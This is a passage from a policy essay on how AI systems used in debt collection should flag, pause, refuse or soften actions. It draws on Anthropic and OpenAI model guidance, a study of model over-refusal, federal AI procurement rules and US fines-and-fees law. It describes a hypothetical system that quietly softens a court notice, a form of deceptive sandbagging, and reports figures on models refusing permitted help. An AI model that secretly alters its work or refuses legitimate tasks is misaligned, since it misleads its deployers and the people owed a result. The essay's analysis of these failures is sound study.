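The Pungs stood to lose about $192,000, so a $50 review would have been worth paying for if the chance of a mistake was above roughly 1 in 3,800. The chance would be higher than that in almost every foreclosure, so a person should check validity before each one.

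### The price of a wrong flag

If each flag takes a minute to review, the 1,350 flags take 22.5 hours. At $30 an hour, the collector pays $675 to find 400 invalid debts, or less than $2 each. One minute may be optimistic, since the Los Angeles court's attorneys take about four minutes per file and still miss serious defects. At four minutes per flag, each invalid debt would still cost less than $7 to find.

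An automatic refusal is much more expensive. If the average debt is $500, refusing to collect any of the 1,350 debts blocks 950 valid ones worth $475,000. On the same evidence, refusal is justified only if collecting an invalid debt does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as blocking a valid one (950 divided by 400). Collection probably does that much harm when it means an eviction, but not when it means a reminder letter.

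A short pause costs something in between. In the experiment at the Chinese lender, four days of weaker collection left repayment 0.7 percentage points lower a year later, which is about $3,300 on $475,000. The AI was still calling borrowers during those four days, so stopping calls entirely would probably cost more. Still, a pause while someone looks at the file would prevent much of the harm to people with invalid debts at a small part of the cost of refusal.

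Flags that take little effort to raise can become useless if reviewers stop reading them. A clerk who finds that seven of every ten flags are wrong may begin to approve files by habit. A deployer can test for this by adding files with known defects and counting how many the clerk catches.

### Five possible responses

| Response | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The checks relevant to this step pass | Send a reminder for a documented balance |
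| Add information | The information is accurate and applies to this debtor | Mention the free way to pay |
| Flag | A specific fact that another person can check | Report a bank receipt for a payment missing from the ledger |
| Refuse openly | Strong evidence that the claim is invalid or unlawful, or an unresolved doubt before an irreversible step | Decline to garnish wages for a debt discharged in bankruptcy |
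| Soften | The deployer's agreement | Propose a letter without the threat of a lawsuit, and send it if approved |

Adding information requires the least evidence about the debt, because a true statement about how to dispute a bill also helps someone whose debt is valid. But the information must be accurate, since a debtor who is wrongly told that her debt is too old to sue on may ignore a summons. Whether a debt is too old depends on which jurisdiction's law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates for an AI system, including the place where it operates and the location of the deployer or user. For a debt lawsuit, the court's location and the contract usually matter more than the location of the servers.

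A useful flag goes to someone who can act on it and identifies the record, the problem and the date of the next step. The deployer should decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. The system can reasonably send a reminder letter after a few days without a reply, but it should wait for an answer before a foreclosure or a warrant.

Refusing openly leaves the decision with people. The system declines to prepare the garnishment and notifies the deployer, who can correct the file or have a lawyer do the work. If the process is fully automated and nobody receives the notice, the refusal could block collection indefinitely, so a deployer that allows refusals also has to assign someone to receive them.

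Softening a notice without telling the court can mislead the court and harm the debtor, even when it is meant kindly. Suppose a court tells its system to warn the driver that a second $50 late fee is due on Friday. The system considers the fee unfair and sends a friendly note with no deadline. The court's records show that it warned her, so the court is wrong about what its system did. The driver, who might have found the money by Friday, now owes another $65 once the agency adds its 30%. Nobody reviews the fee, because nobody knows that the system objected. If the court's instructions leave the wording or the length of a payment plan to the system, choosing the gentler option isn't softening, because the court has already agreed to it.

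### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, addresses this kind of hidden resistance. Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it should make clear that it isn't helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". Anthropic rules out "deceptively sandbagging", which means doing worse work on purpose while implying that it is the model's best. The friendly note with no deadline fits that description fairly well.

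When Claude has doubts about a task, Anthropic generally prefers "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" to more drastic unilateral action. Claude may lack context that would explain a suspicious file, often can't verify what it reads, and may be looking at false evidence planted to provoke it. Because many copies of the model run at once, one mistake can also recur across thousands of conversations. These concerns all apply to a collection system, which has access to the ledger but not to the phone call in which a clerk resolved the problem.

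Anthropic also wants Claude to raise concerns before a task begins rather than abandon it halfway. If a collection system takes money from a bank account and then refuses to record the payment, the debtor has lost the money and still appears to owe it. The system should therefore run the validity check before the first step it can't undo.

Refusal is still not a safe default. Anthropic considers unhelpfulness a real drawback, and asks Claude to follow a business's unexplained instructions when they plausibly have a legitimate reason, with less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. It also suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and treat its reply as a policy for all of them. The same reasoning applies to the 10,000 accounts, where a refusal that seems right for one sympathetic debtor may block mostly valid debts when the system applies it to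 every similar file.

A debtor's protection under these rules depends partly on the task. A debtor who talks to a collector's Claude-based agent is probably a "user" in Anthropic's terms. Claude should not threaten users, create false urgency or withhold information in ways that damage their interests, whatever the collector wants. A debtor who is only named in a garnishment file is a third party. Claude should give her interests some weight, but it works for the collector. Debtors therefore have less protection when Claude prepares paperwork for seizing wages or a home, where mistakes can do the most damage.

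Anthropic's revised usage policy, which takes effect on 12 November 2026, fills part of this gap. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, the policy requires qualified human oversight for decisions affecting people's finances, legal rights or livelihoods, and disclosure to those people that AI played a part. A decision to garnish wages would seem to fall under these requirements, though a routine reminder may not.

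OpenAI updated its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, calls for good judgment where instructions run out, combined with "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". The update adds explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, and clearer guidance on authorisation and side effects, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users rank below developers. A collector that builds a calling agent is a developer, so its instructions normally outrank the debtor's. But if freezing an account would make a rent payment fail, the failed payment is a side effect, and on a natural reading of the guidance the model should report it.

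In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz finds the document much like its predecessor but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Collection files are full of hard cases, such as a surcharge that a lawyer could defend on either of two readings. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully match the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Both companies' documents therefore describe how their models are meant to behave, which may differ from how they do behave.

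### How models treat unjust rules

The nearest evidence comes from *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), a study of what language models do when people ask for help breaking unjust rules. The researchers used a model to generate 1,290 short requests, each from an imaginary person facing a rule. In some cases the authority had no right to make the rule, or the rule was unjust or absurd. In others the rule was sound, but someone applied it unfairly or the person had a compelling reason for an exception. The control cases had fair rules that deserved compliance. Sixty-one cases involved creditors or insurers.

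Another model screened each case for obvious injustice by judging whether a politically moderate, impartial person would immediately agree that the rule was unjust. The researchers rejected any case where such a person could plausibly defend the rule. In one of their examples, a housing association charges every home the same amount for a pool that only the owners of expensive houses may use. A flat charge for a pool open to everyone would be much less clearly unjust.

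Eighteen model configurations then answered the requests. They failed to help in 75.4% of the 19,430 responses about unjust or unfairly applied rules. The models discussed whether the rule deserved compliance in 57.5% of responses, though the true rate is probably lower, because the AI judge credited models with such reasoning more often than human reviewers did. More than half of the refusals included this discussion. Models declined 59.6% of requests even when those requests didn't call for dangerous knowledge.

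The 75.4% includes flat refusals as well as replies that offered sympathy, general information or a legal route instead of the workaround the person wanted. The researchers also left out requests for help with a complaint or a legal challenge, so the figure doesn't show that models refuse to help debtors dispute a bill. For many debtors, a pointer to the dispute process would be a better answer than the workaround.

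The study concerns people trying to escape a rule, whereas a collection system enforces one. A model that treats every rule as deserving compliance might plausibly refuse the debtor and readily assist the collector, but the study didn't test this. Its filter also removed contested charges, which account for much of the difficulty in collection.

Its finding about recognition probably does carry over. If a model can explain what is wrong with a rule and still give the same answer, a collection system that writes "possible duplicate charge" in its notes may still demand the full amount. A deployer should check what the system does after writing such a note. One test is to prepare pairs of files that differ in one fact, such as whether they contain Ben's settlement letter, instruct the system to collect, and count how often the letter stops the demand.

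The control cases, which involve fair rules, matter just as much. Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of the requests about bad rules, more than any other model, but also with 33.5% of those about fair ones. Across all models, the figures were 24.6% and 4.2%. Grok-4 was thus 1.7 times as likely to help against a bad rule as against a fair one, compared with almost six times for the models together. Its help is therefore weaker evidence that a rule is bad, even though the gap between its two rates is slightly larger. A vendor that advertises how many extractive files its system catches should have to publish the false positive rate alongside that number.

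### When good debts go uncollected

Lenders set the price of credit partly by what they expect to recover, so wrongly blocking debt collection can eventually make credit more expensive for other borrowers. Julia Fonseca's *Less Mainstream Credit, More Payday Borrowing?* (2023) compared people in US states that tightened restrictions on debt collectors with people in neighbouring states that didn't. The restrictions reduced access to mainstream credit and increased borrowing from payday lenders, which charge much more. Charles Romeo and Ryan Sandler, economists at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, reported in 2021 that such laws reduce access to credit and raise interest rates, but only by small amounts. It seems fairly well established that these restrictions reduce access to credit, but less clear by how much.

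Those laws made valid debts harder to collect along with invalid ones. With a perfect validity check, lenders would lose only money they were not owed. In the example, the cost to other borrowers comes from the 950 valid debts, not the 400 invalid ones, so the evidence is a reason to reduce false positives rather than to drop the check. The evidence also concerns consumer lending. A court that stops collecting a fine does not make credit cards more expensive, though it may lose revenue and some deterrence.

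A single collector's mistakes are unlikely to affect the price of credit. But if many lenders use the same model, one badly chosen threshold could delay the collection of similar debts at all of them, much as a new law would, though without legislative debate.

### How a deployer could reshape the bill

A collector that knows the criteria can change its bills to pass them. Suppose the system must report any file in which the add-on ratio exceeds 0.5 (again an illustrative figure). The $299 bill fails at 0.66. The honest way to pass is to cut the late charges from $119 to $90, which saves the driver $29. Other ways save her nothing:

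- The court bills $220 at the start and takes off $40 for prompt payment. A late payer loses the discount and owes another $79 in collection charges. She still pays $299, but the ratio appears to be 0.36.
- The court offers a payment plan that replaces the old debt with a new one of $299. All of it now counts as principal, so the ratio is zero.
- The court moves the $119 to a separate account for "collection services". Neither account has any add-on charges.

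The system can defeat all three by following the original ticket instead of the account. It compares the smallest payment that would have settled the matter on the first day, $180, with the total the late payer must now pay, $299. This requires the ticket number on every later account, and the deployer controls whether it is included.

A deployer can also withhold information. If the file has no itemised charges, the check returns "unclear", and the system may still go ahead with a minor step such as a letter. The system should therefore count the unclear results for each deployer. If the share of files without itemised charges jumps from 5% to 40% just after the criteria take effect, somebody should investigate the reason.

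Splitting the work among AI agents has a similar effect. If one adds up the balance, another writes the letter and a third makes the calls, none of them has the whole file. Anthropic hopes that treating replies as policies will help Claude notice when people divide a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, but a model can't take into account pieces it never receives. A deployer that wants to solve this problem could attach the full ledger to every task.

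Auditors can look for evasion by comparing ratios across files. If many files have a ratio of 0.49 and hardly any have 0.51, the deployer is probably setting its bills to stay just under the threshold. That isn't necessarily bad, since the court that cuts its charges to $90 would produce the same pattern. Auditors can tell the difference by checking whether late payers now pay less in total than before.

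The easiest way for a collector to avoid these checks is to buy a different system. The models that Pattison and colleagues tested helped against bad rules in 7.7% to 58.0% of cases, depending on the model, so a collector who dislikes one model's objections could probably find another that objects less. Criteria built into one company's model can't prevent this. Creditors could require the checks in their contracts with collection agencies, and regulators could require them of all collectors, whichever model they use.

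## Whether the criteria carry a political judgment

If regulators required every collector to use these checks, a city that relies on late fees could object that it was being made to bill people according to someone else's politics. Whether the city is right depends partly on what it means by "neutral".

### Three meanings of "neutral"

A rule is neutral in aim if its authors did not design it to favour one side. It is neutral in justification if the reasons for it don't depend on one side's contested beliefs. It is neutral in effect if it helps and hinders every side equally.

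Philosophers drew these distinctions in debates about how a state should treat rival ideas of a good life, such as religious and secular ones. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls wanted basic institutions to be neutral in aim, but he dismissed neutrality of effect as impracticable because any lasting institution helps some ways of life win followers. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz distinguished between a government trying to help rival ideals equally and leaving those ideals out of its reasons for acting, and argued that a good government need do neither. Will Kymlicka replied in *Liberal Individualism and Liberal Neutrality* (1989) that liberals such as Rawls need only neutrality of justification.

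It would also be unreasonable to require a collection check to have politically neutral effects. Suppose rival parties run North County and South County, and duplicate charges appear on 50 of every 1,000 bills in North County and 10 in South County. A perfect check would flag bills in North County five times as often. To flag both counties at the same rate, it would have to miss 40 duplicate charges per 1,000 bills in North County or wrongly flag 40 correct bills per 1,000 in South County.

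Rawls helps less with the other two meanings than he may seem to. He wanted the state to be neutral between ideas of a good life but not between ideas of justice, and he had firm views on how a society should share its burdens. Whether poorer people should pay smaller fines is a question of justice, so the criteria need their own defence.

### What developers test for

AI developers mostly aim for even treatment. Fortune (2025) reports that in November 2025 Anthropic described its goal for Claude as "political even-handedness", which means treating opposing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". Anthropic measures this with Paired Prompts, which compares a model's responses to requests on the same topic from opposite political sides. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) explains that the score reflects how well the model engages with opposing perspectives,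 and that Anthropic also counts refusals. Anthropic concedes that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias". OpenAI also runs its own tests for political bias.

These tests cover how a model talks about politics, but a collection system mostly acts on files. A model could discuss court fees even-handedly and still flag every one it processed.

### What the US government requires

President Trump's July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into the models' outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

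In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), White House budget director Russell Vought instructs agencies applying the order to write the principles into contracts, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy's document of the same title (2026) supplies one such clause. Hickok (2026) objects that Vought's approach lets vendors evaluate themselves.

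The order is still in force, and Vought's memo runs until December 2027 unless his office extends it, but agencies differ in how strictly they apply the principles. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, adopted a clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that a June draft would have banned partisan bias outright, while the final clause requires only "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who doesn't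 know exactly what that phrase means and worries that officials could use it against content they dislike. The Pentagon seems stricter. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a senior procurement official, in a memo of 20 October, called compliance with the White House directives mandatory and gave staff contract templates.

These rules bind federal agencies as buyers, so they would cover a model that the Internal Revenue Service bought to draft tax notices, but not one that a city court or a private collector uses. Under the rules, a flag that two surcharges fund the same courthouse is a checkable factual finding, while a remark that courthouse surcharges are unjust looks more like unsolicited ideological content. The exception for judgments that users can see also suggests showing the deployer every criterion and threshold as a simple safeguard.

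Refusals might have caused more trouble under GSA's March 2026 draft, *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, which stated that a model "must not refuse" to produce outputs because of its vendor's discretionary policies. A vendor that built in a rule against garnishing wages on doubtful debts could have breached that term. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June version narrowed the licence that contained the term, and GSA has since replaced the draft.

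### The argument that the criteria can't be neutral

A critic could accept all of this and still argue that the criteria are political however carefully a vendor words them:

1. Nobody can choose the markers without a view of which burdens are fair.
2. Nobody can set a threshold without deciding whose mistakes matter more.
3. People who call a practice "extractive" condemn it as well as describing it.
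4. A system that acts on the criteria second-guesses a legislature.

Each of these premises is at least partly true, but they don't all do the same damage.

### A view of fair burdens

All five markers describe harm to debtors. A creditor could propose another list, with markers for debtors who hide assets, send the same empty dispute four times, or have the money and don't pay. Choosing the first list over the second looks like taking a side.

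A collection system already works for the creditor, which partly answers the objection. Its job is to collect unpaid money, and that job gives nobody a reason to find the mistakes that the markers cover. But the objection does apply to a badly built system. The ledger behind the $299 traffic bill might omit a $20 payment, or it might omit a $20 charge that the court lawfully imposed. A system that reports only the missing payment favors the debtor, so the validity check should report errors in both directions.

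A view about fair burdens need not be partisan. For example, a libertarian can hold that nobody should pay the same debt twice because a second demand takes someone's property, and a socialist can hold it because such demands tend to hit people who can't afford a lawyer. When people with opposed beliefs support the same check for their own reasons, its justification is about as neutral as a rule's can be. So although all five markers rest on a view about fair burdens, this counts against some much more than others.

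### Whose mistakes matter more

The premise about thresholds comes from Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call this problem inductive risk.

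It applies directly to refusals. Let $p$ be the chance that a debt is invalid, $H$ the harm of collecting an invalid debt and $B$ the harm of blocking a valid one. Refusing does less expected harm when

$$pH > (1-p)B, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad will refuse when $p$ is above 50%, while someone who thinks wrongful collection is nine times as bad will refuse when $p$ is above 10%. In the earlier example of 10,000 accounts, an account flagged by one check had about a 30% chance of being invalid, so these two people would disagree about it even if they agreed on every fact in the file.

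Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, since they can report probabilities and let others decide. Rudner had already answered this objection: a scientist who settles on a probability of 30% accepts a claim about the strength of the evidence, and that claim can also be wrong.

Jeffrey's idea is still useful in collection because disagreement about the weights matters much less when the response is cheap. Suppose a one-minute review costs 50 cents and would find any mistake. Someone who puts the harm of wrongly collecting $500 at $500 should want the review whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.1%, and someone who puts it at $50 should want the review above 1%. Both would send the account with a 30% chance of a mistake to a person, though they would still disagree about whether to refuse it.

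A deployer that sets no threshold still makes a value judgment, because a system that collects on every file operates as if wrongful collection did no harm. Few creditors would defend that judgment in public. The deployer can take a threshold from existing law, but that threshold also reflects a value judgment, one already made by a legislature or a court.

### A word that condemns

Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage "thick". The facts limit when people can use these words, but using them also expresses a judgment. "Extractive" works the same way. Because the working definition includes the word "justifies", nobody can apply it in full and stay neutral about the practice.

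The obvious remedy is for the system to describe the charges in its messages to clerks without calling them "extractive". The system can report that late charges come to 66% of the amount first due, and a reader who thinks 66% is reasonable can still agree that the figure is right. Similarly, under Claude's Constitution, Claude should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones on contested political subjects.

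Philosophers who follow Williams doubt that the two parts can be separated so easily. The criteria cover a card fee when the debtor has no free way to pay, but not a fee for express delivery. To draw that distinction, someone first had to see what was wrong with the card fee. A person who didn't see that might not know how to apply the rule to a new kind of charge.

This seems right about how people write markers but less right about how they apply them. Researchers could test it by giving the same 200 files to reviewers from opposite parties and measuring how often they agree on a marker. If they agree about as often as reviewers from the same party do, people can apparently apply the marker without sharing the judgment behind it. If only opponents of court fees can apply it reliably, the marker is still a thick concept, one that mixes description with a value judgment, even though it includes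 a number.

### Second-guessing the legislature

Kolt and colleagues base their case for law on its public accountability, which gives a city's fee schedule a stronger claim to obedience than a vendor's threshold. If a legislature allows a $50 late fee and a vendor's model treats it as suspect, voters can reasonably question the vendor's authority, since they did not elect it.

The best reply is that a flag doesn't override anyone, since the court can read it, disagree and still collect the $50. Some checks enforce what the legislature enacted, as when a system finds a charge that no statute allows. Legislatures also leave many details open, and quite possibly nobody ever voted on whether the agency's 30% applies to the late fee as well as the fine.

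A critic can answer that flags still put pressure on officials. If a system sends a thousand accurate reports about one fee and none about another, officials will spend their time on the fee they keep hearing about. Reporting a fee schedule once instead of file by file reduces this problem, but the system's choice of targets still needs testing.

Silent compliance has political effects too. If clerks at a court have always waived one late fee in five, usually for people who call with a good reason, software that never waives a fee raises the total charged by a quarter without a vote. Legislators who set the fee when people enforced it may not have intended that burden. If the software flags the change, at least someone who answers to the public can see it.

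Refusing to collect a lawful charge because it is harsh is a more political act than flagging it. The refusal overrides the legislature in that case until a person steps in. If harshness is the only problem, the system should flag the charge and continue collecting it.

### Ranking the markers

Since every marker depends on some value, the useful comparison is how widely people dispute that value.

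| Marker | Value it needs | Who could reasonably reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful validity | People should pay only what they owe | Almost nobody |
| Fee stacking | One lapse or one expense should lead to one charge | Legislators who fund each programme separately |
| Collection costs above the principal | The cost and harm of collecting should be in proportion to the debt | People who think strict enforcement keeps others honest |
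| Poverty penalty | Being unable to pay should soften the consequences | People who think debtors should bear the cost of delay, whatever its cause |
| Regressive incidence | Poorer people should not pay a larger share of their income | People who think the same offence or service should have the same price |

An objector could reverse this order and argue that regressive incidence, ranked last, is the most objective of the five markers. Anyone with the income data can calculate a Suits index and get the same −0.30, but validity takes judgment, and trained annotators disagreed about it when they read court files.

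The objector has ranked the markers by how easy they are to measure, but the political judgment comes later, when someone treats a measurement as grounds for complaint. A person who calculates an index of −0.30 and sees no problem has made no mistake, since they may think a parking space should cost everyone the same. But seeing no problem with collecting a debt that has already been paid is a misunderstanding of what a debt is. The index also flags every flat charge, which makes regressive incidence an even weaker marker.

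Creditors can raise a harder objection, that demanding proof is itself a political position, because strict rules let some people escape debts they owe and may make credit more expensive for everyone else. This is true, and it's why consumer groups and the collection industry fight over documentation. They disagree about how much proof to require, but neither side says that collectors should keep money nobody owed. The dispute is part of Rudner's problem of thresholds, which affects all five markers, so it isn't a reason to rank validity lower.

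The middle of the ranking is less certain. The cost marker ranks below fee stacking because it counts what debtors lose as well as what the collector spends. If it counted only the collector's spending, it would probably rank above fee stacking, since hardly anyone wants a city to lose money on collection for no benefit. Poverty penalties also vary in how contested they are. Since *Bearden*, the Supreme Court has restricted jailing people who tried to pay and couldn't, and objecting to that is much less contested than objecting to a late fee. Pattison and colleagues screened out such disputes in advance, which a collection system can't do.

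### The swap test

Paired prompts could show whether a system applies the criteria evenly. A tester would take one file, replace only the charge with one that the opposite political camp favours, and compare how the system handles the two versions. Vought mentions prompt pairs on political topics as one bias test that vendors might run, and the Department of Energy lists the same kind of analysis for checking compliance.

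The $299 bill can be used to test for political judgment by labeling the $180 first due as a court fee, a congestion charge, a gun-permit fee or child support, while keeping the $50 late fee and the 30% surcharge the same. In US politics, congestion charges and gun-permit fees draw most of their support from the left, strict collection of court fees draws more from the right, and child-support enforcement has supporters in both camps. Under every label, the late charges are 66% of the original sum, and $15 of the surcharge comes from charging 30% on the late fee. A system that reports these facts for the court fee should report them for the other three.

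One pair is weak evidence because a model's output varies from run to run. Suppose a deployer runs 200 pairs, each with a court fee in one version and a permit fee in the other. The system flags both versions in 120 pairs, neither in 56, only the court fee in 18, and only the permit fee in 6. Only the 24 mismatched pairs help show whether the system treats the two fees differently. A system with no preference would split them roughly 12 to 12, and chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 only about 2% of the time, so the deployer should look for a reason.

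The criteria need a similar test, because real charges differ in more than their labels, and some of those differences should change the answer. A fair way to use a difference is to state it without naming the charge, then accept the result for every charge that shares it.

If congestion charges are excusable because drivers can avoid them, so are gun-permit fees, since nobody has to own a gun. A narrower version of this defense excuses a charge only if the payer has an affordable way to do the same thing without paying it. A commuter with a good bus service has one, but someone who wants to keep a handgun lawfully in a city that requires a permit does not. On this version, the permit fee is harder to defend than the congestion charge, even for people who support both.

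Gun permit fees and court fees can also be compared on cost recovery. In *Kwong v. Bloomberg* (2013), a federal appeals court upheld New York City's $340 fee for a three-year handgun licence, largely because the fee did not exceed the cost of running the licensing scheme. Anyone who finds that persuasive should also object when a court fee exceeds the cost of the court's service. Permit fees rarely lead to collection, though, because an applicant who doesn't pay gets no permit. The remaining objection is that a flat fee weighs more on poor people, and anyone who raises it against court fees has to raise it against gun permit fees too.

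Child support cases test whether a system applies the poverty marker evenly. A South Carolina court jailed Michael Turner for 12 months over arrears of about $5,700 without finding that he was able to pay. In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the procedure violated his right to due process. If a system would have stopped to check for that finding before Brown went to jail over her traffic fines, it should do the same for Turner, however little sympathy people have for a father behind on child support.

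Pausing the collection itself is different because the harm depends on who is waiting for the money. A city's budget can absorb a late fine, but a child may go without necessities if child support is late. That risk raises $B$ in the formula for refusals, so a system can demand stronger evidence before it holds up the payment. Without naming the type of charge, the rule can require better evidence for a pause whenever the person waiting for the money depends on it. The rule also protects a crime victim who is owed restitution, which even people who dislike court debt would recognize.

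Graders can disagree about how to score the pairs. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes using OpenAI's GPT-5 to grade 250 prompts as a check on Claude's grading. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. A collection test can avoid much of this disagreement by recording actions, such as whether the system raised a flag, what figure it gave and whether the letter went out. Choosing the pairs is also political, so the deployer should let critics from each camp nominate some.

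A system that flags every charge will pass the swap test, and so will one that flags none. The deployer should therefore also test the system on sound bills and bills with known errors for each kind of charge, and check that it flags all the bills with errors and none of the sound ones.

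## Taking the standards from law, professions and cross-party agreement

People dispute the values behind every marker, so a vendor that invents its own thresholds can be criticized for setting them when nobody elected it. It can instead take them from enacted law, standards that judges and lawyers have written for courts, positions that rival political camps share, or a policy that the deployer has published. Someone still has to choose the source, but a critic can look it up and check whether the system follows it.

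### Enacted law

Law covers doubtful validity best, because statutes set deadlines for suing, limit what a collector may add to the debt and sometimes list the documents a debt buyer needs. It covers the other markers unevenly. The Netherlands caps collection charges in proportion to the debt, but the United States has no general cap of that kind. *Bearden* limits when courts can jail people who can't pay. Hardly any law treats a charge as wrong because it takes a larger share of a poor person's income.

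The US limit on taking wages is a good example of a threshold that a system can borrow. Besides capping the creditor's share at a quarter of disposable earnings, it protects the first $217.50 a week, which is 30 times the federal minimum hourly wage of $7.25. The limit that leaves the worker more money applies. For someone with $240 a week after compulsory deductions, the two limits are

$$0.25 \times 240 = 60 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 240 - 217.50 = 22.50,$$

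so the creditor can take $22.50. The system needs no view of its own about poverty to apply this, because Congress has already supplied one.

The same threshold shows how laws become outdated. The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 since 2009, so the protected amount has stayed the same while prices have risen by roughly half. The limit also doesn't apply to tax debts or child support.

Law can also permit what a marker is meant to detect. In *Pung*, the U.S. Supreme Court let a county take a whole house over a $2,242 debt, as long as it sold the house fairly and returned the surplus. Justice Alito added that the Court was not deciding whether tax sales are good policy. An AI system that relied on that ruling to limit debtors' losses would have no limit.

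### Federal guidance since 2016

Much of what US agencies publish about debt collection is guidance, which explains how an agency interprets the law but is not law. An agency can issue or withdraw it quickly.

The *United States Department of Justice “Dear Colleague” Letter* (2016) gave state courts seven principles on fines and fees. The first was that a court must establish that someone could have paid before jailing them for nonpayment. Attorney General Jeff Sessions revoked the letter in December 2017. Months earlier, the US Commission on Civil Rights had recommended that the department keep promoting it, according to the ABA Journal's *Justice Department rescinds guidance on excessive court fines and fees*.

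In April 2023, the Justice Department issued a replacement, the *Dear Colleague Letter to Courts Regarding Fines and Fees*. It updates the case law, covers children as well as adults, and sets out the duties that anti-discrimination law places on courts that receive federal money. The department now keeps its announcement of the letter on an archive page that it no longer updates. Archiving the announcement doesn't withdraw the letter, and the department does not appear to have withdrawn it by October 2026, but a court can't safely assume that the department stands behind it.

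The department has also repeatedly changed how much weight its lawyers can give to guidance. Sessions restricted its use in 2017, Merrick Garland lifted the restrictions in 2021, and Pam Bondi restored them in February 2025, in a memo described in Foley & Lardner's *Renewed Prohibition on Use of Sub-Regulatory Guidance* (2025). On 18 September 2026 the department put a firmer version into the Justice Manual, its rulebook for its lawyers. The manual already stated that guidance lacks the force of law, but the new wording is more explicit that guidance can't create binding standards for judging whether someone has complied with a statute, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Revises Justice Manual on Non-Binding Guidance and Qui Tam Dismissals* (2026). The revision also drops a passage that let the department's lawyers rely on guidance in any appropriate and lawful circumstances. But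 guidance can still serve as evidence that someone met or missed the standards of their profession, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises Justice Manual To Limit Reliance On Agency Guidance* (2026).

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) made a larger change on 12 May 2025, when it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. One was a 2022 opinion that the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act does not allow collectors to charge a fee for paying a debt by phone or online if neither the contract nor any law mentions the fee. A system built in 2023 could have used this opinion to set a simple threshold of zero for phone and online payment fees unless a contract term or a statute names the fee.

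It is unclear whether the CFPB now thinks that opinion was wrong. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawals as not necessarily final. In its summary of the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the National Consumer Law Center adds that the bureau did not question the content of any document. That seems slightly overstated, because a footnote in the CFPB's notice (2025) criticises an earlier opinion for suggesting that large banks can't charge customers for certain account information when the statute is silent on fees. The dispute over payment fees also depends on what a statute's silence means.

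In July 2025 the bureau also decided not to reissue its advisory opinion on collecting medical debt. Collection industry plaintiffs had sued over the opinion, arguing that it imposed new rules without evidence or public input, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Will Not Reissue Medical Debt Advisory Opinion* (2025). However, Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025) notes that the bureau was still pursuing debt-collection cases that June and had left some guidance in place.

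### Should a criterion survive the repeal of its source?

Whether a criterion should change when one of its sources is withdrawn depends on what else supports it. *Bearden* was still law when Sessions withdrew the 2016 letter, so there was no reason to change the check for a judge's finding on ability to pay.

The payment-fee threshold is harder to apply because the statute still stands but the CFPB's interpretation of it is no longer in force. A federal appeals court read the statute in much the same way in *Alexander v. Carrington Mortgage Services* (2022), and its rulings bind federal courts in five states from Maryland to South Carolina. A system working in those states can still treat an unauthorised payment fee as invalid. Elsewhere, it should mark the fee "unclear" and flag it, unless a local court has settled the point.

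Sometimes the law is the only support for a threshold. Suppose a state repeals a law that capped collection charges at 15% of the amount first due. The driver with the $299 traffic bill owes a $69 collection surcharge on an original $180. An AI system can still report that the surcharge is 38% of the original amount, but it can no longer call the surcharge unlawful or refuse to add it on that ground. If the court wants to keep the 15% limit, it has to adopt the limit as its own policy.

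Taking the standards from law means that officials can remove protection from debtors by repealing a rule, and legislators are entitled to do so. When a legislature debates a cap and removes it, it has made a decision about that cap. But an agency that withdraws 67 documents because it wants to issue less guidance has decided very little about any one of them, so a deployer has more reason to look for other support before it drops a check based on one.

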